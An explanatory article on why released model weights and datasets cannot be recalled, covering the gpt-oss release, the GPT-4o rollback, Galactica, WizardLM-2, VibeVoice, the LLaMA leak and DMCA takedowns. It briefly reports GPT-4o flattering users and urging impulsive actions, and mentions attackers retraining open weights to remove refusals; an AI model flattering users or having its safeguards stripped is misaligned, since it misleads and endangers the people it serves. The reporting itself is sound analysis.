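# Incident response when released model weights or datasets cannot be recalled

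## Why a released model or dataset cannot be called back

Incident response is the work of limiting the damage, repairing the cause and telling the people affected after someone finds that a computer system has failed or done harm. This work is unusually limited when anyone may download the AI model or dataset involved, because the publisher can delete its own copy of the files but has no control over the copies other people have made. Developers, hosting sites and authorities faced this problem repeatedly between 2019 and 2026, in cases ranging from a leaked language model to an image dataset containing child abuse material.

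### Weights and datasets as files

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, a suitable computer and some freely available software can run the model.

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. For example, OpenAI released the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion parameters (here, another word for weights), most of them compressed to 4.25 bits each, for a total of 60.8 GiB, or about 65 gigabytes. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub (a website that stores models and datasets for users to download), the file listing for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* shows these weights as 15 files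 of 4 to 4.7 gigabytes each, next to a licence and some small settings files. All of it fits on a 128-gigabyte memory stick. The smaller gpt-oss-20b takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Nothing in the files contacts OpenAI or checks whether the user still has permission.

A dataset is also a set of files. It may contain the texts, images or recordings themselves, usually with labels, or only a long table of web addresses from which the user downloads them. A model trained on a dataset also keeps what it learned even if every copy of the dataset disappears.

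### How copies spread

People usually download a released model or dataset from a hub to a folder on their own computer. Hugging Face's documentation page *Environment variables* gives the folder's location and describes a setting that stops all contact with the hub, so that the software uses only the stored files. Someone who downloads a model on Monday can therefore keep using it if the publisher deletes the repository (the model's folder on the hub) on Tuesday.

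That person can also pass it on. A mirror is an unchanged copy offered from another account, site or file-sharing network. The *gpt-oss-120b* repository from an account named the-qa-company is close to a mirror. It holds 65.3 gigabytes of files under the same model name, with some new settings files added. A torrent is a mirror without a central server. Each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, and the file stays available as long as the participants hold all the pieces between them.

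A derivative is a model or dataset made from an earlier one, for example by further training, compression, merging or filtering. The hub page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* has listed 62 fine-tunes (versions with further training), 54 quantizations (versions that store the numbers less precisely to save space), 21 adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and 2 merges with other models. Some derivatives are made from other derivatives. For example, a user called 66ton99 started from an existing conversion of *gpt-oss-120b*, rather than OpenAI's files, to make a version for a different software package.

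The same hub page has shown 3,626,226 downloads in a single month. That isn't a count of copies, since one company may download the same files thousands of times, but nobody has a better number. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million of the hub's models and found family trees with many generations of derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original. More than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent, according to a measurement that *modelDNA* (2026) cites. Licence terms also get lost as models are passed on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 93.4% of the models it audited had no licence file.

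### Two OpenAI models in 2025

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. OpenAI released an update to a hosted model and a new open-weight model within four months of each other, and the two releases illustrate the difference.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt beforehand that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements and a small trial with users looked good. Late on Sunday night, it changed the system prompt, the standing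 instructions that a provider places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. They did not have to do anything to get the older version, because they had never had copies of the newer one. The rollback could not undo the preceding days' conversations with the faulty version, but it prevented new ones.

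OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss. It wrote in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the released models to get past their refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". So before the release, its staff trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. An internal advisory group concluded that even these versions fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability. Such a test can make a regretted release less likely, but if it misses something, the publisher still can't add protections or revoke access.

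Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare these two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They argue that OpenAI could reverse the other decision but could not have reversed the release of gpt-oss, even if it had wanted to, because no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review produced with the help of over 100 experts, also concludes that once weights are available for public download there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It adds that the host of a closed model can fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and that companies that have built the faulty version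 into their products inherit the fault.

This idea predates 2026. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) called the open release of weights irreversible, and Özcan and colleagues wrote of "no undo button". These works needed no experiment to establish this, because it follows from how people copy files, but claims about how much the partial measures achieve do need evidence. Irreversibility also benefits whoever holds a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own devices can keep sensitive data to themselves.

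### Withdrawal, takedown and recall

Measures to withdraw a model or dataset differ in which copies they affect, but news reports tend to use "pulled", "removed" and "recalled" interchangeably.

- **Withdrawal**: the publisher stops offering the model or dataset. Existing copies are untouched.
- **Takedown**: a host removes or disables a model or dataset that it stores, on request or on its own initiative.
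- **Recall**: someone gets existing copies returned, deleted or disabled.

The European Union's AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. Withdrawal covers any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so an attempt that gets nothing back still counts as a recall. The definition of recall concerns systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy at home seems to fall outside it.

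Responders can act in three places. The easiest is the repository or download page that the publisher runs. The publisher can withdraw the files there in minutes without anyone's consent, but this only prevents further downloads from that source.

The next group is copies on cooperating hosts, meaning hubs and other sites that will act on a well-founded request. Someone has to find these copies before requesting their removal. A mirror under the original name is easy to find, but a compressed derivative with a new name and no stated parent is harder. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models without their original refusals, attributes the continued circulation of such models to redistribution.

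Only the holder can delete a copy in private hands, such as one on a laptop, a company server or the computer of someone sharing it by torrent. In practice, the same is true of copies on sites that ignore removal requests. A publisher can ask or warn the holders it knows of, and a court or regulator can sometimes give them orders, but for most public downloads the publisher has no list of who downloaded the files.

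### What the starting point changes

How much a response can achieve depends a good deal on how the trouble began.

A publisher cannot stop a leak by withdrawing its files, because the copy that spreads is somebody else's. But it has given no public licence, so it can tell hosts that every copy is unauthorised. Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They warn that stolen weights of a closed model could come without any of the mitigations that might accompany a deliberate release.

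A publisher that regrets a release controls the main source and may act within hours, but its chance of recalling the files depends on how many people downloaded them in that time and under what terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets recipients redistribute the files and build on them. A publisher that chooses such a licence and then changes its mind cannot simply tell a host that the mirrors are infringing.

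The remaining case is a fault discovered in a model or dataset already in wide use, perhaps years after its release. By then there are local copies, derivatives and products. Most of the holders have done nothing wrong and might well cooperate if told about the fault, so finding and informing them matters more here than removing it quickly. Records are especially poor for datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of some 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named the datasets used to train them, so the publisher of a faulty dataset can't look up which models were trained on it.

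### How many copies are likely to remain

Removing most copies is very different from removing all of them. Suppose there are n copies and a response removes each one independently with probability p. The expected number left is n(1 − p), but the probability that none remain is pⁿ, because all n removals must succeed.

With 20 copies and p = 0.9, two copies are expected to remain, and the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, about 12%.

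| Copies (n) | Chance of removing each (p) | Expected number left | Chance that none is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.004% |

For a 50% chance of removing all 20 copies, each removal would need a success rate of about 96.6%. These inputs are made up, and nobody knows how many copies of a popular model exist.

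The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that copies are deleted independently, which fails in both directions. One host can delete many copies with a single decision. If all 20 copies sit on the same site, and the site has a 0.9 probability of deleting all of them and otherwise deletes none, the expected number left is still two, but the chance that none remains rises from 12% to 90%. Under the *DMCA takedown policy* of GitHub, a code-hosting site, a copyright complaint against a repository does not automatically disable its forks (copies made by other users on the site). But if the network of repository and forks exceeds 100 repositories, and the complainant states that a representative sample infringes, GitHub may disable the whole network. It did so with 403 repositories after a notice from Meta (2023).

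Private copies make full removal much less likely. For a copy on an unknown person's disk, p, the chance of removal, is close to zero, which brings the whole product close to zero even if every host cooperates. The number of copies, n, can also grow during the response, because anyone with one of the two remaining copies can upload it again.

A response to a popular release will nearly always fail if its aim is to eliminate every copy. But harm depends on how many people get a copy and what they do with it, not simply on how many copies exist. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible even though existing copies still work. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from hubs creates "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but that motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

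How much that barrier helps probably depends on the kind of misuse. Removing the copies that turn up in an ordinary search could prevent a large share of the damage when it grows with the number of casual users, as with tools for making sexual images of real people. It would do very little against a skilled group willing to look for the files for a week.

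## Publishers withdrawing their own models: Galactica, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta withdrew part of one of its own model releases within days, and Microsoft did so twice. No court or government ordered them to. Both companies still controlled the main download source, so these cases give a fair idea of what a withdrawal can do under good conditions. Meta closed a website but left the weights up, one group at Microsoft deleted weights, and another deleted program code but kept linking to weights.

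### Galactica

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. *Galactica* (2022), by Ross Taylor and eight colleagues, describes how they trained it on a curated collection of scientific text to help researchers find and organise knowledge. The largest version of the model solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model with more than four times as many parameters. Its Hugging Face page, Facebook's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, lists five versions, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters.

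On 15 November Meta published the weights and opened a public online demo. The company advertised that Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists who tried it found that many of its answers were false. It attributed non-existent papers to real researchers, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its answers to his questions were all wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus found that 85% of an article it generated about him was incorrect. The demo also returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of an automatic filter.

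Meta closed the demo on 17 November, its third day. Vice quotes the company as saying that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper's results. The Hugging Face page had its own text box for trying the model, and the change log of Facebook's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that a Hugging Face employee switched it off on 18 November. On 6 December an account named mkardas, apparently the paper's co-author Marcin Kardas, added a logo to the page, which suggests that there was no plan to remove it.

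Meta never withdrew the weights. They were still on Facebook's official page for the model in July 2026. The page listed 701 downloads of the largest version over the previous month and carried a warning that the model often hallucinates (produces fluent but false statements). Papers with Code's *galai*, the official software package for running Galactica, was also still available.

Meta ended only the hosted service. This fully cut off access through the site because visitors had never had a copy of the model, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o worked for the same reason. To keep using Galactica, visitors had to download it and run it themselves. The largest version needs about 240 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, though the smallest would run on an ordinary laptop. Closing the site did not affect text that visitors had already generated, and Black's main worry was that such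 text would end up in real scientific submissions.

A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, explained in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta had closed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Pineau thought Galactica hallucinated less than other models of the time, but that people had expected a finished product and got a research project. Pineau also said she still received many requests for the model. Since anyone can download it, the requests suggest that some people thought Meta had withdrawn the model when it closed the demo.

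Withdrawing the demo also lost Meta a way to learn what scientists would ask a language model. Galactica's first author gave this as part of the team's reason for the demo, in a post that Willison (2023) reproduces. The first author also wrote that eight overstretched people had released a demo of a base model (one without the later training that makes a model follow instructions) "without checks", and that four disclaimers about hallucination had not been enough. When Meta released its next language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Asked why, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, pointed to the reaction to Galactica.

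### WizardLM-2

The second case is much closer to an attempt to take back the weights themselves. On 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, had 141 billion parameters. The team made it by further training Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and rated it only slightly behind a version of GPT-4 in human comparisons. The team said on Hugging Face that the weights of the 8x22B and 7B models were already there and that a 70B model would follow "in the coming days".

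The weights disappeared within hours. About 20 minutes after the deletion, a user asked what had happened, and WizardLM apologized. It said the team had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. The team was completing the test quickly and would then release the models again, it said. Slashdot, quoting the technology publication The Information, reports that Microsoft requires approval by a Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent or disturbing content.

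By then other people had the files. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several of them had re-uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Microsoft declined to comment. A re-upload by alpindale became the standard copy. Its file history, in *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, dates it to 16 April, the day after the release. It was still up in July 2026, when its page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads over the preceding month, about 14 times the figure for Galactica's largest version on Meta's own page.

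People can also use the mirror without downloading it. Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, still offered alpindale's copy in May 2026 through its listing *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024).

The promised re-release does not seem to have happened. In June 2026, WizardLM, the Hugging Face account that had made the announcement, had no public models. But the withdrawal appears to have worked for the 70B model. The team had not yet uploaded it when they deleted the other weights, so outsiders had nothing to mirror.

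A few hours was too long because only one downloader had to upload the model again. If each downloader has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none of N downloaders does is 0.99ᴺ, which drops below 50% at 69 downloads and below 1% at 459. The 1% is invented, but withdrawing a model probably raises the real figure, since people have little reason to mirror a model that its publisher still offers.

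### An outside test of WizardLM-2

OctoAI, a company that hosted open-weight models for developers, had put WizardLM-2 8x22B on its service just before Microsoft deleted it. It kept the model running and, with the testing company Vijil, ran a toxicity test of its own that same week. Vijil took prompts from a public benchmark called RealToxicityPrompts, from a model it had built to provoke bad answers, and from human experts. It selected the most provocative prompts in each category, 9,900 in all, and used a separate detection model to judge whether each response was toxic. OctoAI published pass rates for WizardLM-2, for the base model underneath it, and for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an earlier Mistral model trained to follow instructions. They correspond to these numbers of failed prompts:

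| Category | Prompts | Failed by WizardLM-2 8x22B | Failed by base Mixtral 8x22B | Failed by Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult | 1,000 | 35 | 244 | 46 |
| Profanity | 1,000 | 36 | 204 | 36 |
| Severe toxicity | 1,000 | 26 | 202 | 32 |
| Identity attacks | 1,000 | 0 | 132 | 10 |
| Flirtation | 1,000 | 6 | 70 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 1,000 | 7 | 63 | 5 |
| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
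| Adversarial attacks | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuation | 2,850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OctoAI's headline scores, where 100 would mean no failures, were 98.33 for WizardLM-2, 89.46 for the base model and 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The first two are plain averages of the pass rates in the nine categories. The third looks like a mistake, because the pass rates for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct average 98.49, slightly above WizardLM-2. However, WizardLM-2 failed fewer individual prompts, about 112 compared with about 136 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The two models therefore seem to have been about equally toxic, without the five-point gap that OctoAI reported.

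The comparison with the base model is more reliable. Base Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had released for anyone to download the week before, failed about 949 prompts, more than eight times as many as WizardLM-2. By this measure, the model Microsoft withdrew was considerably less toxic than the one it was built on.

WizardLM-2 could still have failed Microsoft's review. Vijil mainly measured whether the model's own language was offensive, while Microsoft's board, by The Information's account, looks at whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. A polite model can still help with dangerous tasks, and further training that improves how well it follows instructions could also make it more useful to a malicious user. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a reassuring result because it was offering the model to customers. Still, its test was the closest substitute users had for the missing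 one.

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice is a family of speech models from Microsoft. The company's GitHub repository, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), has a dated news log that gives most of the sequence:

- **25 August 2025**: Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers.
- **5 September 2025**: After 11 days, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", and took the code down.
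- **3 December 2025**: Microsoft released a different model, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, for fast speech from a single speaker.
- **21 January 2026**: Microsoft added a speech recognition model, which turns recordings into text.

Microsoft has not said what the misuse was. The repository lists impersonation, fraud and disinformation through deepfakes (here, fake recordings of real people) among the risks, so the misuse was likely voice imitation.

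Microsoft now says in the repository that it removed the VibeVoice-TTS code. In an earlier wording, preserved in a user's copy from December 2025 (ivanrdg, 2025, *VibeVoice*), Microsoft said it had disabled the whole repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No publisher could meet that condition for code and weights that people had already downloaded, and Microsoft was right to drop it. A user's copy on GitHub keeps whatever the repository contained when the user made it, so a copy from those 11 days in August and September would still contain the deleted code.

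In May 2026, more than eight months after removing the code because of misuse, Microsoft still linked to weights for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of VibeVoice-TTS on Hugging Face. The same table listed the option to try the model as "Disabled". Oddly, the link led to the part of the release that is expensive to make. Removing the code inconveniences newcomers, because the weights need a program to run them. But that program is small and easy to copy, and a skilled programmer could probably write a new one from Microsoft's technical report.

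Microsoft's response in the December model, VibeVoice-Realtime, was to limit the voices users could imitate. A text-to-speech model of this kind imitates a sample of speech, called a voice prompt, so users who can supply their own samples can imitate anyone they have a recording of. Microsoft supplied the voice prompts for VibeVoice-Realtime only in embedded form, already converted into the numbers the model works with. Users choose from the voices provided and have to contact Microsoft if they want another. The stated reasons, preserved by ivanrdg, were to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to shorten the delay before the first sound.

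This makes the new model safer, since an ordinary user can no longer just give it a recording of a neighbour or a politician. But it reduces misuse of VibeVoice as a whole only if people switch, and people intent on imitating a voice have the least reason to. The new model also produces only about ten minutes of speech by one speaker, so someone making a long podcast with several voices would still prefer the August model. A redesigned replacement probably works best when it is also better at the job, because then most people will switch even if they don't care about safety.

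### Whether a publisher can take back a permissive licence

Deleting a download page does not cancel the permission that came with the files. The WizardLM team released the 8x22B and 7B WizardLM-2 models under Apache 2.0, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. As far as copyright is concerned, someone who downloaded the models on 15 April 2024 could therefore lawfully upload them again the next day, and anyone who downloaded that copy got the same permission.

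Under Apache 2.0, anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence and keep certain notices, and a user who sues over patents in the work loses the licence's patent permission. These conditions depend on what the recipient does, so a publisher's change of mind doesn't trigger them.

The MIT licence, another common permissive licence, is less clear about revocation. It permits anyone who obtains a copy to use, change, distribute and sell it, but it does not call this permission irrevocable, set a time limit or include a procedure for ending it. Some lawyers argue that, under US law, a publisher can revoke a permission that it gave for free and never promised to keep in place. Others usually reply that people have relied on the licence to build on the work, and that a court would be reluctant to let the publisher turn them into infringers afterwards. Even a publisher that won this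 argument would have to notify and pursue the people holding copies, most of whom it could not identify.

A licence that restricts use can still be irrevocable. Galactica's weights are under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Under its terms, the licensor may stop distributing the material at any time, but doing so does not end the licence. So if Meta had deleted the weights in 2022, researchers could have kept sharing them for non-commercial purposes.

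Microsoft might also have argued that the WizardLM-2 researchers had no authority to license the model, because they had skipped a mandatory approval. This would have been difficult, since the team's announcement pointed to a collection under Microsoft's own Hugging Face account, and the law generally protects outsiders who reasonably rely on such an appearance of authority. The main mirror was still up 27 months later with its Apache 2.0 label, so any objection Microsoft may have made to it did not succeed.

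Meta had a copyright claim over its leaked LLaMA weights. A publisher without such a claim can still ask a host to remove copies under the host's own rules, because a licence that lets people share a model does not require any website to store it. The publisher can also choose different terms for the next version.

### What withdrawal breaks

Many programs contain only a model's address on a hub, and a software library fetches the files the first time the program runs. The sample code on Galactica's page, for example, names "facebook/galactica-120b". If the publisher deletes that repository, or moves the files to another account without leaving a redirect, the program fails on a new machine. A machine that has already stored the files can keep working.

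Around the end of 2024, an organisation page named WizardLM Team listed ten of the team's older models, including WizardCoder for programming and WizardMath for mathematics, but not WizardLM-2. In June 2026, the account that had announced WizardLM-2 listed no models at all. A developer looking there for an older model might well conclude that it was gone, even if the files still existed under the other name.

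A developer can fix a broken program by pointing it to a mirror, but the program then depends on a stranger's copy. In the case of WizardLM-2, Featherless serves alpindale's copy, five small web applications on Hugging Face use it, and a public leaderboard has evaluated it. If alpindale deleted the repository, those users would face the same problem Microsoft caused when it withdrew the model in 2024. They also have to trust that the files are unchanged, which they can check only if someone recorded the originals' hashes (short codes computed from the files) before Microsoft deleted them.

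OctoAI limited its risk by offering the model under the generic name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and labelling it experimental, so that it could later replace it with a better one under the same name. This sensible precaution suits a hosting company better than a researcher who needs the exact same model to repeat an earlier experiment.

### Is it worth withdrawing anyway?

The best argument for withdrawal is that it deters casual users. Galactica supports this most clearly, because when the demo closed, people without suitable hardware or technical knowledge lost the easy way to use the largest model. But Meta achieved that without removing the weights. WizardLM-2, which Microsoft deleted, is a harder test, and the effect there looks weak. A mirror is on the same hub under the original name, and a commercial host lets people use the model without their own hardware. The mirror's 9,808 monthly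 downloads show that the deletion didn't make the model hard to get. They can't prove that it had no effect, because nobody knows how many people would have used WizardLM-2 if Microsoft had left it up.

Supporters of withdrawal can also argue that a company that deletes a model warns customers not to build on it and shows its own staff that the release rules are serious. This may have been most of what Microsoft gained from deleting WizardLM-2. But copies often carry no such warning. The page for alpindale's mirror reproduces the launch announcement, including the favourable comparisons with GPT-4, and has no notice that Microsoft withdrew the model or why. Someone who finds it today could easily take it for a normal release. Microsoft handled VibeVoice better by keeping the repository open and putting a dated explanation on the front page. Emptying a repository and leaving a notice there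 seems preferable to deleting it, since links and search results lead to the old address.

Critics of withdrawal can point to the attention it attracts. OctoAI described a surge of interest after WizardLM-2's deletion, when Reddit users demanded a model they presumed was toxic and many people mirrored it. Some of that interest would have come anyway, because the team had launched the model with much publicity and strong benchmark results. But the deletion produced headlines about a forbidden model and gave people a reason to save a copy immediately. Galactica's users had no such reason to hurry, because Meta took a quieter approach.

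Copies also stop improving when the publisher abandons the model. A publisher that keeps its repository can correct the documentation, add test results and release a repaired version at an address people already use. After a deletion, this work falls to whoever runs the most popular mirror, and that volunteer may lack the training data or the interest to do it. Withdrawing WizardLM-2 embarrassed Microsoft, and users never got the tested model that was supposed to justify the withdrawal.

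Speed still matters when a release is only partly complete, as the unreleased 70B model shows. For weights that are already out, the case for withdrawal depends mostly on how bad the fault is. If a model does something seriously harmful that comparable models don't, withdrawing it is probably justified even if this reduces casual use only modestly, breaks some software and attracts a few days of publicity. A missed test is different, because nobody yet knows whether anything is wrong. Microsoft could have finished the test first and published the result, although this would have meant offering an unreviewed model for somewhat longer. The delay would have done little harm if the model passed, and if it failed, Microsoft could at least have told everyone who had a copy what the problem was.

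## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023, three months after closing the Galactica demo, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted researchers to study the models without making them available to everyone, so it took applications from people at universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories, and decided each one separately. Successful applicants received the weights under a non-commercial licence.

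This arrangement, known as gated access, kept the weights out of general circulation for a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of all four models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. At two bytes per parameter, the models total about 236 gigabytes. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found they matched. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

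People wanted the files because the models were very good for their size. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on many benchmarks. The smaller model could run on a single data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

### What Meta said and did

Meta would not discuss the source of the torrent. In a statement printed in full in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". This could mean that an approved researcher shared the files or that someone got approval under false pretences. The company still thought its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness", and Fortune's *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that Meta did not intend to end its open research.

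Users quickly uploaded the weights to Hugging Face and GitHub, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to the article *Runaway LLaMA*. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly shared the text of one request and warned users not to upload the weights.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the public still had little access while any malicious person who looked for the model could find it. This seems right about the first weeks. Gated access depends on every recipient keeping the files private, so each approval adds to the risk of a leak, and honest researchers without approval are the people most likely to avoid the torrent.

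### How a DMCA notice works

Meta relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Under this law, a website that follows a four-step procedure when a copyright owner complains does not have to pay damages for what its users upload.

1. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the host a signed notice. It has to identify the copyrighted work, say where the infringing copy is and give contact details. The sender must state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner.
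2. The host promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. It can refuse, but then it loses its protection and the owner may sue it.
3. The host tells the user, who can send a counter-notice. The user must identify the removed material and swear, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the host removed it because of a mistake or misidentification. The user must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
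4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. It then restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having filed a lawsuit to stop the user.

Nobody in this procedure decides whether the complaint is correct. GitHub says it does little more than check that notices meet the formal requirements, and it leaves the merits to the parties and their lawyers. A sender can be liable for damages for knowingly misrepresenting an infringement, but faces little risk for relying on a debatable legal theory.

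The procedure also favours the owner in practice. Material can be removed within a day, but restoring it takes at least two weeks and requires users to tell a large company who they are and where it can sue them. An anonymous 4chan user is unlikely to do that.

Users who file a counter-notice can get their material restored without a court ruling. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes a complaint from the games company Take-Two alleging that a fan project contained leaked source code. GitHub took the project down in early December, and its developers filed a counter-notice on 22 December. Take-Two did not sue, and GitHub restored the project.

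### The notice against llama-dl

OpSec Online, an outside firm acting for Meta, sent the company's best-documented notice to GitHub on 20 March 2023. The notice targeted llama-dl, a repository run by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who was helping to distribute the leaked model. The repository held a script for downloading the weights from another server, not the weights themselves. Meta accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of its property, wording that covered the script. The notice identified the copyrighted work only as LLaMA, with a link to the announcement, and did not specify whether the claim concerned the weights, the program code or both.

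By the next day GitHub had disabled the 403 repositories, llama-dl and 402 forks. It included the forks because OpSec had written, in one sentence of the notice, that all or most of them infringed as much as the original.

Presser disputed the notice. A draft counter-notice dated 31 March, apparently written by a language model, argued that LLaMA was trained on publicly available data, that copyright does not protect facts or ideas, that in a neural network the expression cannot be separated from the idea, and that weights are functional. It isn't clear whether GitHub received this version. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, relaying a Business Insider report, reported that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, that GitHub restored the material, and that Meta apparently took no further legal action.

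If GitHub received the counter-notice on Friday 31 March, the law required it to restore the repository between 14 and 20 April. Meta's notice would then have kept llama-dl offline for about four weeks, during which the torrent stayed available. To keep it offline longer, Meta would have had to sue over a download script and risk a ruling that nobody owns a copyright in model weights.

### Whether copyright covers weights at all

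*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) concludes that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in most cases. One reason is that US copyright protects only what a human creates. A developer's staff choose the training data, the model's structure and some settings, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison applies at least as well to people who train models.

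Their other reason is that weights are functional. US copyright does not protect any procedure, process, system or method of operation, no matter how someone writes it down. Weights are, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output.

The main reply compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright protects object code even though people can't normally read it. Someone who downloads LLaMA also copies the entire file, whereas many of the cases denying protection to functional parts of software involved a competitor who copied only an interface. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from a program that a human wrote, and that weights have no such original.

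A developer could also argue that its choices are creative enough to count as authorship. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats this as an open question. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* accepts that high-level control over training might be enough, but finds the objection about function harder to overcome. The developer could instead claim the training data as a creative compilation, but this argument is weak for a model trained on whatever was available online, and a right in the dataset would not automatically extend to the model.

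The legal developments of 2025 and 2026 mostly favour the sceptics, although none settles the matter. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright does not cover material generated purely by AI, or material over which humans had too little control. The report addresses model outputs, but its reasoning extends easily to weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that copyright requires a human author. It also held that an employer cannot own a work as its employees' product if no human wrote it. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Ham recounts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) reports that there was still no settled precedent on weights and describes copyright protection as unlikely.

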